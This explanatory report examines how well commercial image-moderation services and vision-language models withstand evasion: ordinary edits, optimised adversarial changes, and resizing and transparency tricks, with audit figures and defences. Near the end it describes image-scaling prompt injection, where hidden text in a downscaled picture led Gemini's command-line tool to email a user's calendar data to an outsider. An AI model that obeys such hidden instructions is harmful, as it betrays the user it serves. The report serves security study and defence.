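# Can commercial image-labelling services keep up with camouflage-style evasion?

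## What does it mean to camouflage an image from a labelling service?

An image-labelling service is an online product, paid or free, that takes an image and returns labels, scores or matches. Shops use these services to sort product photos, websites to screen uploads, and identity-checking firms to compare a selfie with a driving licence. A moderation service is one whose labels indicate whether an image breaks a policy, such as a ban on nudity or gore. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offer one. Some customers now use a vision-language model for the same job, which is a general AI model that takes images as input and produces text.

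Camouflage-style evasion means changing an image, a file or an object so that people still see what it is while the labeller misses or misnames it. Blacking out a photograph doesn't count, because it hides the content from people as well as from the labeller. The weakness that this evasion exploits is older than the labelling services. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004, and to 2013 for the neural networks that label images.

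### One image, from file to label

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation page for the company's free moderation service, shows the full result for a single frame from a war film. Most services follow roughly the same steps to produce a result.

The service first decodes the file, unpacking a compressed format such as JPEG into a grid of coloured dots. How much of the file it reads depends on the format. For example, Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* notes that Google's service reads only the first frame of an animation.

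Most image models work on a grid of fixed dimensions, so the picture usually shrinks at some point between upload and scoring. Google asks customers to do some of the shrinking themselves, because 640 by 480 pixels is enough for most labelling and larger pictures take longer to process without much gain in accuracy. Faces and small print need more. A 640 by 480 picture has 307,200 pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. The model therefore receives about 920,000 numbers and has to calculate any resemblance to a battlefield from them.

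The model turns the numbers into scores, one for each category on the vendor's list. The war-film frame gets 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and almost zero for sexual content. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, that it had built the model on GPT-4o, its general model at the time, and had calibrated the scores to reflect how likely the content is to match the category.

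Then the service compares each score with a threshold. Here it flags violence, at 0.86, but not graphic violence, at 0.38. Amazon's scores run from 0 to 100, and by default the service withholds any label below 50, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*. Google returns words instead of scores, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", for the five categories that Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists. These words are based on numbers. When the feature was new, Google Cloud (2016) described a neural network that computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category.

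Customers of a labelling service decide which ratings to act on. Google's 2016 post suggested that staff might check everything rated "possible" or higher. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial moderation services, counted a Google result as unsafe only if it was rated "likely" or higher. The same image, rated "possible", can therefore go to a reviewer on one site and be accepted without review on another. An evader only has to get the rating just below a site's threshold, and doesn't have to make the model mistake a battlefield for a meadow.

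Some images need no camouflage because the service has no category for them. OpenAI's hate and harassment categories, for example, cover only text, so an image sent alone scores zero on both.

### Where each kind of camouflage acts

Someone can camouflage an image before it is taken by printing a pattern on an object that the camera will record. NIST's examples include printed spectacle frames that misled a face recogniser and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. Patterned clothing works the same way. The wearer needs no access to the image file or the labelling service, but the pattern has to work from whatever distance and angle, and in whatever light, the photo is taken.

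Pixel changes alter the numbers that make up an image in order to move the score. Some come from optimisation, in which a program adjusts many pixels slightly until the label flips, and a person may notice nothing. Others are ordinary edits that a person notices at once, but can still easily tell what the image shows. Alecci and colleagues tried seven ordinary edits, chosen without any knowledge of the models, in an audit of about 600,000 queries. All three services reversed some of their own "unsafe" verdicts.

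A rendering mismatch arises at the decoding or resizing step, when the service turns a file into one picture and a viewer's screen shows another. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Under Google's first-frame rule, for example, the service labels only the first frame of an animation, while a browser plays all of it. Unlike other kinds of camouflage, a rendering mismatch can work even when the model makes no mistake. The model labels the picture it receives, so a better model would label the same wrong picture with more confidence.

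A picture hidden inside another picture survives decoding and resizing, so the service receives the same image that the viewer sees. The camouflage affects how the service scores that image. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to work 62 hateful words and symbols into harmless scenes, so that buildings or trees form the message when the viewer steps back. Their three annotators judged that 1,571 of the 1,860 pictures carried the message. They spotted it immediately in 1,031 of those and needed a blurred or shrunken copy for the other 540.

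The researchers then gave the pictures to four commercial moderation services, and none flagged more than 2% of them. That sounds damning, but the same services had also missed most of the 62 messages when nothing disguised them. GPT-4o gives a cleaner comparison. Asked whether the image was hateful, it flagged every one of the undisguised messages and only 2 to 3% of the disguised ones. (OpenAI's moderation service, built on that very model, flagged 3 to 4% of the undisguised messages, presumably because it does not score images for hate.)

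A labeller can also detect a hidden message and still fail to flag it. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) separate failures of perception, where the model misses the hidden text, from failures of decision, where it detects the text but still labels the image safe. They assembled 1,700 images carrying harmful text, about two thirds from the open web, and kept only those that at least two of three annotators could read. When asked to transcribe text hidden in generated scenes, GPT-5 transcribed 0.3% of it. When the text was legible but placed in innocent surroundings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed 64% of it but still passed 84% of the images. Better text recognition would help with the generated scenes but do little for legible text in innocent surroundings.

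### Why a model can fail where a person does not

Training adjusts an image model until it labels a large set of examples correctly, without giving it a definition of, say, a rifle. The model can rely on any statistical regularity that helps, including ones a person wouldn't use or couldn't notice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case that models can be fooled by tiny changes because image collections are full of cues that predict the label well but break under such changes and mean nothing to people. In their experiment, they would alter a photo of a dog, for example, so faintly that a person still saw a dog but a model labelled it "cat", and then file it under "cat". They did this across a whole collection and trained a new model on the result. Although every label in that collection looked wrong to a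 person, the new model did well on ordinary, unaltered photos. The faint alterations must therefore have carried real information about categories such as "cat" that people don't use.

Some failures probably work differently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a separate group of altered images that exploit no such cue and only hit a blind spot in one trained model. A vendor's next version might not have the same blind spot, but its training will still favour a cue that really does predict the label.

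A more familiar account is that models go by surface texture and people by shape. The standard test fills the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that people go by the outline about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used older network, goes by the texture in 70 to 80% of trials. It also found that background texture affects the result, so the test does not measure shape alone. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) directly disputes the simple version of this account and notes that newer model types come closer to human use of shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) still treats a preference for texture as a signature difference between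 networks and people. Its benchmark was children aged four to six, who choose by shape 88% of the time.

Research on hidden pictures suggests that the split between shape and texture is too coarse. Qu and colleagues examined CLIP, the image-reading component of several open models, and found that pictures with the same surface scene had similar internal representations, whatever message they hid. The researchers suspect the cause is the training captions, which mostly describe the obvious content of a photo. This explanation is plausible for the open models but remains a guess for Amazon's and Google's services, since neither company publishes enough about its architecture to check.

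*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that machines and people differ exponentially in the range of images they group under one concept. If so, a vendor who patches one trick at a time leaves nearly all of the mismatch in place.

### Evasion, poisoning and how to count a success

Everything so far is evasion, which means fooling a finished model with an altered input. Poisoning means altering data that a model will later learn from or store as a reference, so that the model fails afterwards. Artists do this when they alter their published work to spoil the image generators that train on it. Tampering with the stored photo that a face-matching service compares new photos against is also poisoning.

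An outsider normally has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see inside the model. Even so, NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an altered input that works. An evader can also prepare the image on a different model and rely on transfer, where an image altered to fool one model also fools another. If different models pick up the same brittle cues, as the dog-and-cat experiment suggests, one would expect some transfer. Transfer weakens when the models differ in training data or design, and the outsider usually cannot tell how much they differ.

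The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled images that the service labels wrongly after they are altered. Suppose a moderation service flags 900 of 1,000 forbidden images. If a tester alters those 900 and the service then misses 270 of them, the attack success rate is 270 divided by 900, or 30%. The 100 images that the service missed from the start do not count, because they passed without camouflage.

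Not everyone counts this way, and the difference can be large. Counting every forbidden image that passed would give 370 out of 1,000, or 37%, for the same service and the same alterations. Alecci and colleagues use the narrower count, starting from each service's own verdict on the clean image. Li and colleagues count every image that passes, which gives GPT-5 a rate of 98.6%. Their figure measures how much harmful material gets through, but finding out how much of that the camouflage caused also requires testing the images before they are altered.

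### Who does this

People who want to avoid surveillance use camouflage so that a camera system fails to detect or match them. Sellers of banned goods need buyers to recognise the item in a listing but the marketplace's filter to miss it. Spammers and phishers need their fake login page to look right to the victim. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 page images that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 deliberate evasions, all made with simple edits and showing no sign of optimisation. This is a useful corrective to the academic literature, much of which concerns optimised attacks, though the pages one detector marked as uncertain show only a small part of what evaders do.

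Researchers test products too, sometimes with the vendor's knowledge and sometimes without. Qu and colleagues reported their findings to the platforms concerned.

The vendor is the "defender" against both the protester in front of the camera and the phisher, because both set it the same technical task. Readers may well sympathise with the protester and not the phisher, but the term applies whichever side they favour.

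### What would count as keeping up

No vendor can promise that nothing will ever slip through. Four measures give a fairer test.

The first is how long a vendor takes to fix a weakness after it is published. OpenAI promises in its documentation to upgrade its moderation model continuously, and warns customers that they may have to readjust their thresholds as a result. Yet OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated June 2026, still describes the September 2024 version, and its performance figures cover only text. A vendor can also fix a weakness elsewhere in the pipeline without announcing it, so outsiders often have to repeat the published test to find out whether the weakness remains.

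Protection against variants of the published trick matters just as much, because a fix that stops only the exact images in a paper achieves little. Li and colleagues tried adversarial training on a small open model, which means they trained it on altered images with their correct labels. The share of camouflaged images that passed fell from 95% to 13.5%. But the share of hidden text that the model could transcribe rose only from 25% to 35%, and the researchers infer that it had mostly learned what the tricks look like. If so, a trick that looks different might well get through.

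Checks also burden honest users, mainly through false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent images that a check wrongly flags, and in the same experiment it rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. On a site that receives a million innocent pictures a day, that increase would raise the number wrongly flagged from 16,000 to 82,000. Delays and extra identity checks are also burdens on honest users.

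The last measure is how much money, skill and querying an evasion takes, and how much it damages the picture. Alecci and colleagues note that the edits they tried are currently nearly free and easy to automate, while the vendor's remedies (repeated checks, extra models, human review) all add expense to every upload. A defence that turned a one-click edit into a week of work would make most spam unprofitable, but it would hardly deter a fraudster who needs only one picture to pass.

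## How often are today's commercial services fooled by altered pixels?

The fullest recent measurement is the July 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues, who tested the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They chose pornography because all three services explicitly cover it, and gave each service the same 1,000 images, randomly sampled from a research collection of more than 500,000. They calculated that about 665 images would be enough to estimate a rate to within five percentage points, and rounded up to 1,000.

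Before any alteration, OpenAI's service flagged 912 of the 1,000 images, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985, and the count included only those images. For Amazon, the researchers treated an image as unsafe if the service returned any moderation label, so an edit succeeded only if it removed every label.

### Seven ordinary edits

Three of the seven edits are fixed, so each always changes the colours of the whole picture in the same way. The other four blur the picture or add noise to it, at a strength the user picks. These are harder to test fairly, because an edit at full strength can destroy the picture, and then "safe" is the right answer. The researchers therefore used a similarity score that compares the structure of two pictures at several scales and gives identical pictures a 1. For each image, they took the strongest version they had tried that scored at or above a chosen limit. The last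 column of the table gives the results for one adjustable edit at a limit of 0.6.

| Service | Clean images flagged, of 1,000 | Success of the three fixed edits | Success of one adjustable edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 985 | 0.8% to 6.3% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI | 912 | 1.3% to 8.1% | 30.4% |
| Amazon | 962 | 1.8% to 44.0% | 45.5% |

Amazon's 44% comes from a single fixed edit. The other two fooled its service in about 2% and 3% of cases. Such a narrow weakness suggests that the training data left out that kind of edit, and it may be fairly easy to fix. But this doesn't fully explain Amazon's results, since its service also did worst on the adjustable edit.

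Each figure covers one edit at a time. Someone who tries all seven on a picture needs only one to work, so the share of pictures that could get past a service is at least the highest rate in its row, and probably much higher. However, a formula determines which versions count as similar enough, and a picture that scores 0.6 may look rough to a person. A spammer may not mind that, but a shop that relies on attractive photos to sell banned goods might.

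The rest of the audit covers only OpenAI's service because it is free, which made hundreds of thousands of queries affordable. Success rates depended heavily on the kind of content. The fixed edits succeeded in 16 to 35% of cases on a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm images, whereas they had succeeded in 1 to 8% on pornography. Averaged over all seven edits, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service and violent ones mostly the hardest. The rates may be higher for the mixed set because more of its images started out just above the threshold, so a small drop in score was enough to get them through.

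The researchers also tried 11,605 memes from a well-known collection of hateful memes. The service flagged 1,337 of the unaltered memes, and the fixed edits reversed 14 to 21% of those verdicts. OpenAI's hate category doesn't cover images, so the service must have flagged these memes for something else, such as violence, and the result is weak evidence of how well it detects hate.

### Have the services improved since 2019?

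Older audits reported much higher rates. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, altered 100 cat photos with noise, rotation and colour changes and sent them to general labelling services. Under noise, the services of Google, Microsoft and the image-recognition company Clarifai got nearly every photo wrong, while Amazon's got about half wrong. (Both researchers worked at Baidu, which sells a competing service that they did not test.)

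An answer counted as wrong if the top label was anything but "cat". This is a harsh test for a service with many labels, because another label only has to score slightly higher. Microsoft's service put "cat" first for only 58 of the 100 unaltered photos, and its escape rate appears to include the 42 it had already missed.

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the 2026 audit because it tested moderation. The researchers collected 100 images each of pornography, violence and politicians and tried them on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba, though not every vendor offered every category. Ordinary edits fooled every service about 100% of the time, but the researchers reached that figure by strengthening an edit until the label changed.

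When the 2026 audit's researchers dropped the similarity limit and ran each adjustable edit through its whole range, between 86% and 100% of the flagged pornographic images passed OpenAI's service at some strength, depending on the edit. On that measure, hardly anything has changed in seven years. It isn't clear that it should have, since any labeller eventually fails as a picture turns into noise. It is more worrying that, for two of the four edits, half of the images that ever passed had done so by about 40% of the maximum strength.

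Both audits tried one fixed edit on pornographic images at Amazon and Google, which allows a fairer comparison. The edit's success rate fell from 11% in 2019 to 1.8% in 2026 at Amazon, and from 4% to 1.1% at Google. In 2019, Amazon had recognised 84 of the 100 original images and Google 90, so that year's percentages represent only about nine images at Amazon and four at Google.

The two audits also defined success differently. Li, Ji and colleagues required a complete reversal of the verdict, whereas the 2026 audit counted a drop from "likely" to "possible" at Google. That looser definition should have raised the 2026 rates, which makes the fall more convincing. However, the 2019 team first shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which gave the services less detail to work with. Amazon and Google have probably got better at handling this one edit, but the numbers don't support a broader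 claim.

In 2021, images altered with a transparency-based method fooled Microsoft's object-detection service 52% of the time and Google's 36%. Object detection is a different task from those in the earlier and later tests, so these figures can't show how the rate changed between them.

The strongest vendor differs between audits. Amazon's general labelling service did best on altered images of cats in 2019, but its moderation service did worst on altered pornographic images in 2026. These are separate products, and a test of one is a poor guide to the other. Goodman and Wei guessed that Amazon had put a lot of work into preprocessing, which means changing an image before the model labels it. If so, that work did not protect the moderation service from the one damaging edit.

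### Changes worked out by a program

Unlike ordinary edits, an optimised change is designed around a model. With access to the model's internals, a program can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each pixel to change the score most. With only black-box access, an outsider can either query the service repeatedly and keep the changes that lower the score, or compute gradients on a different model and rely on the resulting image to fool the service too.

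Li, Ji and colleagues also tried three methods that change selected pixels, two of them guided by the service's answers. Success ranged from 8% to 100% depending on the method, the service and the category. With the two guided methods, the hardest image needed fewer than 3,000 queries and most needed fewer than 1,000. At 2019 list prices, even the most expensive success would have cost less than two dollars, and the researchers paid nothing because they stayed within the free quotas.

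Three tests from 2025 tried newer methods on commercial labelling services, and all three were small. *DP-TRAE* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to protect private photos from unwanted analysis by altering them in a way the owner can later undo. The program prepares the alteration on models whose internals it can access, then refines it by querying the target service. On Baidu's object-recognition service, it pushed the correct label out of the top three for 46 of 50 images (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%). Many of the attacks succeeded before the program had used up its queries, which suggests that much of the success came from the alterations prepared on the other models.

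In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) relied on transfer alone, altering 60 images to fool one older open model and then sending them to Baidu's service, which chooses among more than 100,000 categories. They counted how often the top label was wrong and, as a stricter test, how often the right answer was missing from the top five. Their method beat its rivals by at least five percentage points on both measures. With 60 images, five points is three images, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

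*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the three papers to cover Google and Amazon. Its attack used up to 400 queries per image and changed fewer than 50 pixels. The paper shows examples in which the service's confidence in the right label fell, sometimes to zero, but it doesn't report a success rate or how many images were tried. The examples show that the attack can work on these services, but not how often it does.

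In laboratory tests on three standard models, the same method succeeded in 38 to 85% of cases when each pixel could change only slightly, and in nearly all cases without that limit. The commercial tests also had no limit. In a study with 30 viewers, only 20 of 50 images altered without the limit looked the same as the originals, compared with 49 of 50 altered within it. A few odd dots don't matter to someone who only needs the picture to stay recognisable.

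### Transfer to vision-language models

The larger and more recent tests concern vision-language models. In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported results for eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used 1,000 pairs of images per model. The task was hard because the altered picture had to look like the first image of a pair to a person, while the model had to describe the second.

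These models generally begin with an image reader, which converts the picture into lists of numbers. Some lists summarise the whole picture and others describe small patches. The program uses five open models to adjust the first image until its lists resemble those of the second, both overall and patch by patch. It also varies brightness and colour during this process so that the change doesn't depend on the quirks of one reader. It doesn't need to query the commercial model.

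The researchers asked the commercial model to describe both the altered image and the second image, then had GPT-4o rate how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a success. This test is loose, but unrelated pictures rarely pass it by luck, since the weakest of the older attacks in the comparison passed in only 0.1% of cases.

The new attack succeeded in 75% of cases on average across the first six models, ranging from 67% on GPT-5.4 to 82% on Claude Opus 4.8. Seven older attacks averaged between 0.1% and 59% on the same models. In August 2026 the researchers tested the new attack on five newer models, where it succeeded in 67% of cases on average, ranging from 56% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

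The best older attack, on average, fooled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 45% of cases but the three GPT-5.6 models in only 25 to 32%, so the newer models resisted it better. The new attack fooled the GPT-5.6 models in 56 to 61% of cases, a higher rate than the older attack had achieved against GPT-5.5. Google's models showed no similar gain in resistance, as the new attack did slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's newer model was somewhat harder to fool than its predecessor.

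Other work from 2026 is broadly consistent with these results. *On Success and Simplicity*, which tested pairs of altered pictures and captions, found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that attacks by default transfer less effectively to commercial models than to open ones, because commercial models differ more from the models the attacker uses to prepare the image. Its own method narrowed that gap on all three commercial models it tried. Commercial models' better resistance may therefore come partly from secrecy as well as from training.

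Jia and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust small samples. Their method fooled the first six models in 85.5% of cases on the 100 image pairs they used to choose its settings, but in 75% of cases on 1,000 pairs. The tests on Baidu's service used 50 and 60 images.

Ordinary users can encounter the same failures. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows how the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chatbots responded to altered pictures uploaded through their normal browser pages. All three described a pizza as elephants and a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the chatbots are fooled, but they show that such alterations can still work after whatever processing the website applies to an uploaded picture.

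None of these results directly measures moderation. Jia and colleagues asked the models to describe each picture in at most 25 words, not to judge whether it broke a policy. A model that describes a weapon as a bunch of flowers would presumably also approve the picture. But a customer can ask more specific questions, and a picture altered to make a model answer one kind of question wrongly may not work on another. However, an evader usually has an easier task than these researchers did, since any harmless description will do.

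### What real evaders seem to do

It is doubtful that anyone outside a laboratory goes to this trouble. The phishing study that NIST describes, which found 100 deliberate evasions but no sign of optimisation, is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), this collaboration between industry and academia could not identify a single attacker who used gradients to craft a real attack.

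Later work has not overturned this, at least in neighbouring fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that watches networks for intruders, still cites the lack of concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients. It considers simple, blind changes the most practical because they require no knowledge of the model or access to it. However, anyone with an account can query a commercial image-labelling service, whereas an intruder normally can't query a company's network monitor. Optimising an attack is therefore more feasible against image-labelling services than the network studies suggest.

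The phishing study also can't show that skilled evasion is rare, because the researchers examined only pages that the detector was uncertain about. The detector would have classified a successful optimised page as harmless with high confidence, so the researchers would have missed it however many uncertain pages they examined.

There is little field evidence on images in particular. Goodman and Wei summarise an earlier study of altered pictures from real illicit online promotions. The pictures could get past detectors of explicit content and kept their sexual appeal, although anyone could see the noise and distortion. Researchers often require changes to be invisible, but as *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out, real evaders don't have to meet that requirement. A promoter needs customers to understand the picture but doesn't much care whether they notice the tampering.

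Published lists of "real-world" attacks should also be read with care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. The 2025 tests on Baidu, Google and Amazon belong in the first group. They show a weakness in paid products but aren't evidence that anyone is exploiting it.

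The ordinary edits in the 2026 audit are therefore the more relevant test for most customers, even though the optimised attacks succeed more often. Evaders have used similar edits, and anyone with a photo app can make them. This could change if someone packages the optimised methods as easy-to-use tools. Jia and colleagues have released their code, so the remaining barrier is mostly the skill and computing power needed to run it.

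### From a service's error rate to a website's

An outside audit tests a labelling service on its own, but a website may also check the text around a picture, the account's history and complaints from other users. A picture that fools the labeller still has to get past those checks. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* describes testing models in isolation as a general weakness of the research, since a real attacker has to beat the whole system. How much the extra checks help depends on how much they differ from the labeller. A second image model might be fooled by the same alteration, whereas a check on the account doesn't depend on the pixels.

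Human review is also largely missing from the audits. Alibaba offered human review of suspicious images, but Li, Ji and colleagues left those images out of their test. Alecci and colleagues counted a Google rating of "possible" as safe. For a site whose staff check images with that rating, part of the attack success rate against Google therefore reflects extra work for reviewers rather than forbidden pictures on display. An audit can't measure how large that part is for a particular customer, because it depends on the customer's rules and staffing.

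The attack success rate also doesn't measure how many uploaders try to evade the filter. OpenAI's service passed 88 of the 1,000 pornographic images unaltered. If every uploader used an edit that succeeds 30% of the time, about 274 of the other 912 would also get through, or about 27 if one in ten uploaders did. At that success rate, about a third of forbidden uploads would have to be camouflaged to add as many misses as the service already makes on unaltered images.

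Only the platforms have the upload records needed to calculate the real share. The nearest public figure comes from the phishing study, where deliberate evasions made up about 2% of the detector's doubtful cases, but the share for images may be very different. If the 2% did hold for pornographic uploads, camouflage would add five or six pictures per thousand to the 88.

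## What happens when the service and the viewer see different pictures in one file?

In the audits described so far, the service analysed the same picture that the viewer saw and mislabelled it. In a rendering mismatch, the service analyses a different picture from the same file. The fault lies in the ordinary software that opens, resizes and converts image files, most of which treats a file as if it held only one picture.

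Vendors can fix this kind of problem more directly than most weaknesses in a model, because a programmer can find the faulty step and change it without retraining. Researchers have published versions involving resizing, transparency and high-dynamic-range photos. A fix was available early in each case, and later tests give some idea of whether anyone applied it.

### Resizing

A large image can turn into a different one when software shrinks it to fit a model. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) first demonstrated this in *Seeing is Not Believing*. They fooled the cloud services of Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent without being told how those services resized images. Baidu's service, for example, labelled a picture of a sheep as a grey wolf, with a score of 0.94.

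This is possible because shrinking an image can discard most of its pixels. Suppose a service reduces an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224, a common input size. The original has 1,000,000 pixels and the copy has 50,176. The quickest method picks one original pixel for each pixel of the copy and ignores the others, so it uses only about 5% of the image. Those pixels determine the whole copy, but a person looking at the original mostly sees the other 95%. Other methods blend a few neighbouring pixels, which gives varying degrees of protection.

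| How the software calculates each pixel of the copy | Share of the original it reads |
| --- | --- |
| Picks a single pixel | 5% |
| Blends a block of 2 by 2 | at most 20% |
| Blends a block of 4 by 4 | at most 80% |
| Averages everything in a block of about 4.5 by 4.5 | 100% |

With full averaging, nobody can control the copy without changing much of the original, and then people notice.

The formula behind the table comes from *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020). The share of pixels read is at most (block width ÷ shrinking factor)². The shrinking factor here is 1,000 ÷ 224, or about 4.5. It grows with the size of the upload, so the share falls quickly. Picking single pixels reads only 1.25% of a 2,000 by 2,000 pixel original.

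The researchers then read the source code of three widely used image libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the block small for their common methods, however large the image was. Pillow widened the block to suit the image for every method except single-pixel picking. In a study with 36 people, participants always spotted the hidden picture when the researchers had made the image to fool Pillow's blending methods. All three libraries also offered full averaging, so by 2020 a developer could have closed most of the gap by choosing a different option in software they already had.

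Averaging is slower and can blur details that the model needs. It also leaves traces of a manipulated image in the copy. Quiring and colleagues found these traces too weak to produce the label the attacker wanted, but sometimes strong enough to prevent the correct one.

Their second defence removes the traces. Before resizing, it replaces each pixel that the resizing method will read with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding any others the method will read. An attacker would have to change about half the pixels in a neighbourhood to control its median. According to Quiring and colleagues, even an attacker who knew about the defence could not do this without leaving strong visible marks. Processing time grows with the square of the shrinking factor, which may matter to a service that must answer in milliseconds.

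The researchers described this defence as preventing every variant of the attack, but that claim covers only the resizing step, not the model behind it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an attack that targets the resizing method, its defence and the model together, and finds most existing resizing defences ineffective against it. The two results are compatible because a secure resizer stops someone from substituting a whole new picture, but the model may still misjudge the picture it receives for the reasons covered in the previous section.

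Another approach is to detect manipulated images instead of repairing them. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replaced the entire picture, even when the attacker adapted to the detector. Quiring's team had argued in 2020 that detection wasn't enough, because a system still has to handle the images it rejects. This is less of a problem for a moderation service than for a self-driving car, since a website can send a suspicious upload to a reviewer.

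### Did the resizing flaw persist?

When the prevention work appeared, the researchers' university quoted one of them, Konrad Rieck, as saying that nobody had yet reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). He hoped the defence would keep it that way.

Five years later, major products still had the flaw. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes successful tests of the attack on Google's Gemini assistant (through its website, programming interface and command-line tool), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers. The firm explains that newer models depend less on a fixed input size, but the software around them often still shrinks large images.

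These tests had a different aim from the 2019 work. The shrunken picture contained written instructions that the user could not see in the original, and the assistant followed them. In the main demonstration, the command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an outsider's email address, partly because a connected tool's default configuration approved every action without asking the user. The test on Vertex AI Studio is closer to the labelling problem. The screen displayed the full-size picture while the model received the shrunken one, so even a developer checking the result by eye would have been looking at the wrong image.

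Trail of Bits showed that the flaw was present in August 2025. It published its findings without a reply from Google, so they don't show whether Google accepted it as a flaw or started to fix it.

Later work suggests that the gap remains open more generally. *Chameleon* (December 2025) reports success rates of 87 to 91% in using resizing to pass hidden instructions to vision-language models. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, November 2026) reports an average of 59% across four commercial models on 300 test cases. The practical harm was much smaller. When the researchers tried the images on web agents, which browse and act on a user's behalf, the agents noticed the hidden instructions more often but carried them out in only about 4% of cases.

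Full averaging might not stop this newer kind, because averaging preserves coarse patterns. Some pictures contain a coarse pattern that people can't read at full size but can read when the whole picture is shrunk. Some of the hateful messages in generated scenes were hidden this way. The images made by Zhao and colleagues may belong to this group, since the hidden text in their test couldn't be recovered at 512 by 512 pixels but could be after heavy shrinking.

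Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a service has to transform an image, the firm recommends showing the user a preview of what the model receives. It also warns against relying on whichever resizing method seems least vulnerable. However, its tests aren't evidence against the fix from the 2020 work, because full averaging isn't one of the three methods that the firm's tool exploits.

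These recent tests covered assistants and general models, so they do not show whether the moderation services of Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent still resize images in the way that Xiao and colleagues exploited in 2019.

### Transparency

Some image formats, such as PNG, store each pixel's transparency as a fourth number alongside its red, green and blue values. A screen blends a transparent pixel with the background. Software that discards the fourth number ends up with a different picture.

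Xia and Chen's *AlphaDog*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, examined how 80 open image-recognition models and 20 commercial services handled transparency. Ninety-eight of them ignored it, and the other two, both Google's, filled in a plain black or white background. In one example, people saw a speed limit of 20 on a road sign, but ChatGPT reported 75.

The technique works only on greyscale pictures, or on grey areas within a colour picture, so a seller who needs attractive colour photos would get little from it. Traces of the second picture can also appear if the viewer's software has a different background from the one the image was made for.

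The obvious fix is to blend the picture with a background before labelling it, as browsers and image viewers do, but a developer still has to choose the background colour. Most of the browsers and apps that Xia and Chen checked used white, but the standard image viewers on Windows 10 and the Mac used grey. A service that blends with white will label the right picture for people using most of these programs and a slightly wrong one for everyone else. Xia and Chen also built a detector that examines how brightness values are distributed across a file, and report that it caught all their attack images.

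They told Google, Amazon and Microsoft about the problem. By their account, the responses indicated that the companies were proactively working to address it, and Microsoft made the finding a candidate for its 2024 bug bounty award. They don't quote the responses or say what any of the companies intended to change.

In November 2026, Shen, Gong and colleagues independently tested AlphaDog in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, as a comparison for a new technique of their own. They took 100 sexual images that six commercial moderation services had all flagged when undisguised, applied the transparency trick, and sent them to the same services and to nine vision-language models.

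Only one of the six moderation services, Tencent's, caught the disguised images, compared with eight of the nine vision-language models. Every system caught either all 100 images or none, as expected if the service and the viewer see different pictures, because each system's software opens every file the same way. Rates for the ordinary edits in the 2026 moderation audit varied widely.

The five services that missed everything included those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the three companies that had reportedly been working on the problem. Their efforts may have gone into other products. But Amazon, at least, had a direct reason to check Rekognition, which includes its moderation feature, because Xia and Chen had shown that Rekognition identified a picture of President Biden as President Obama.

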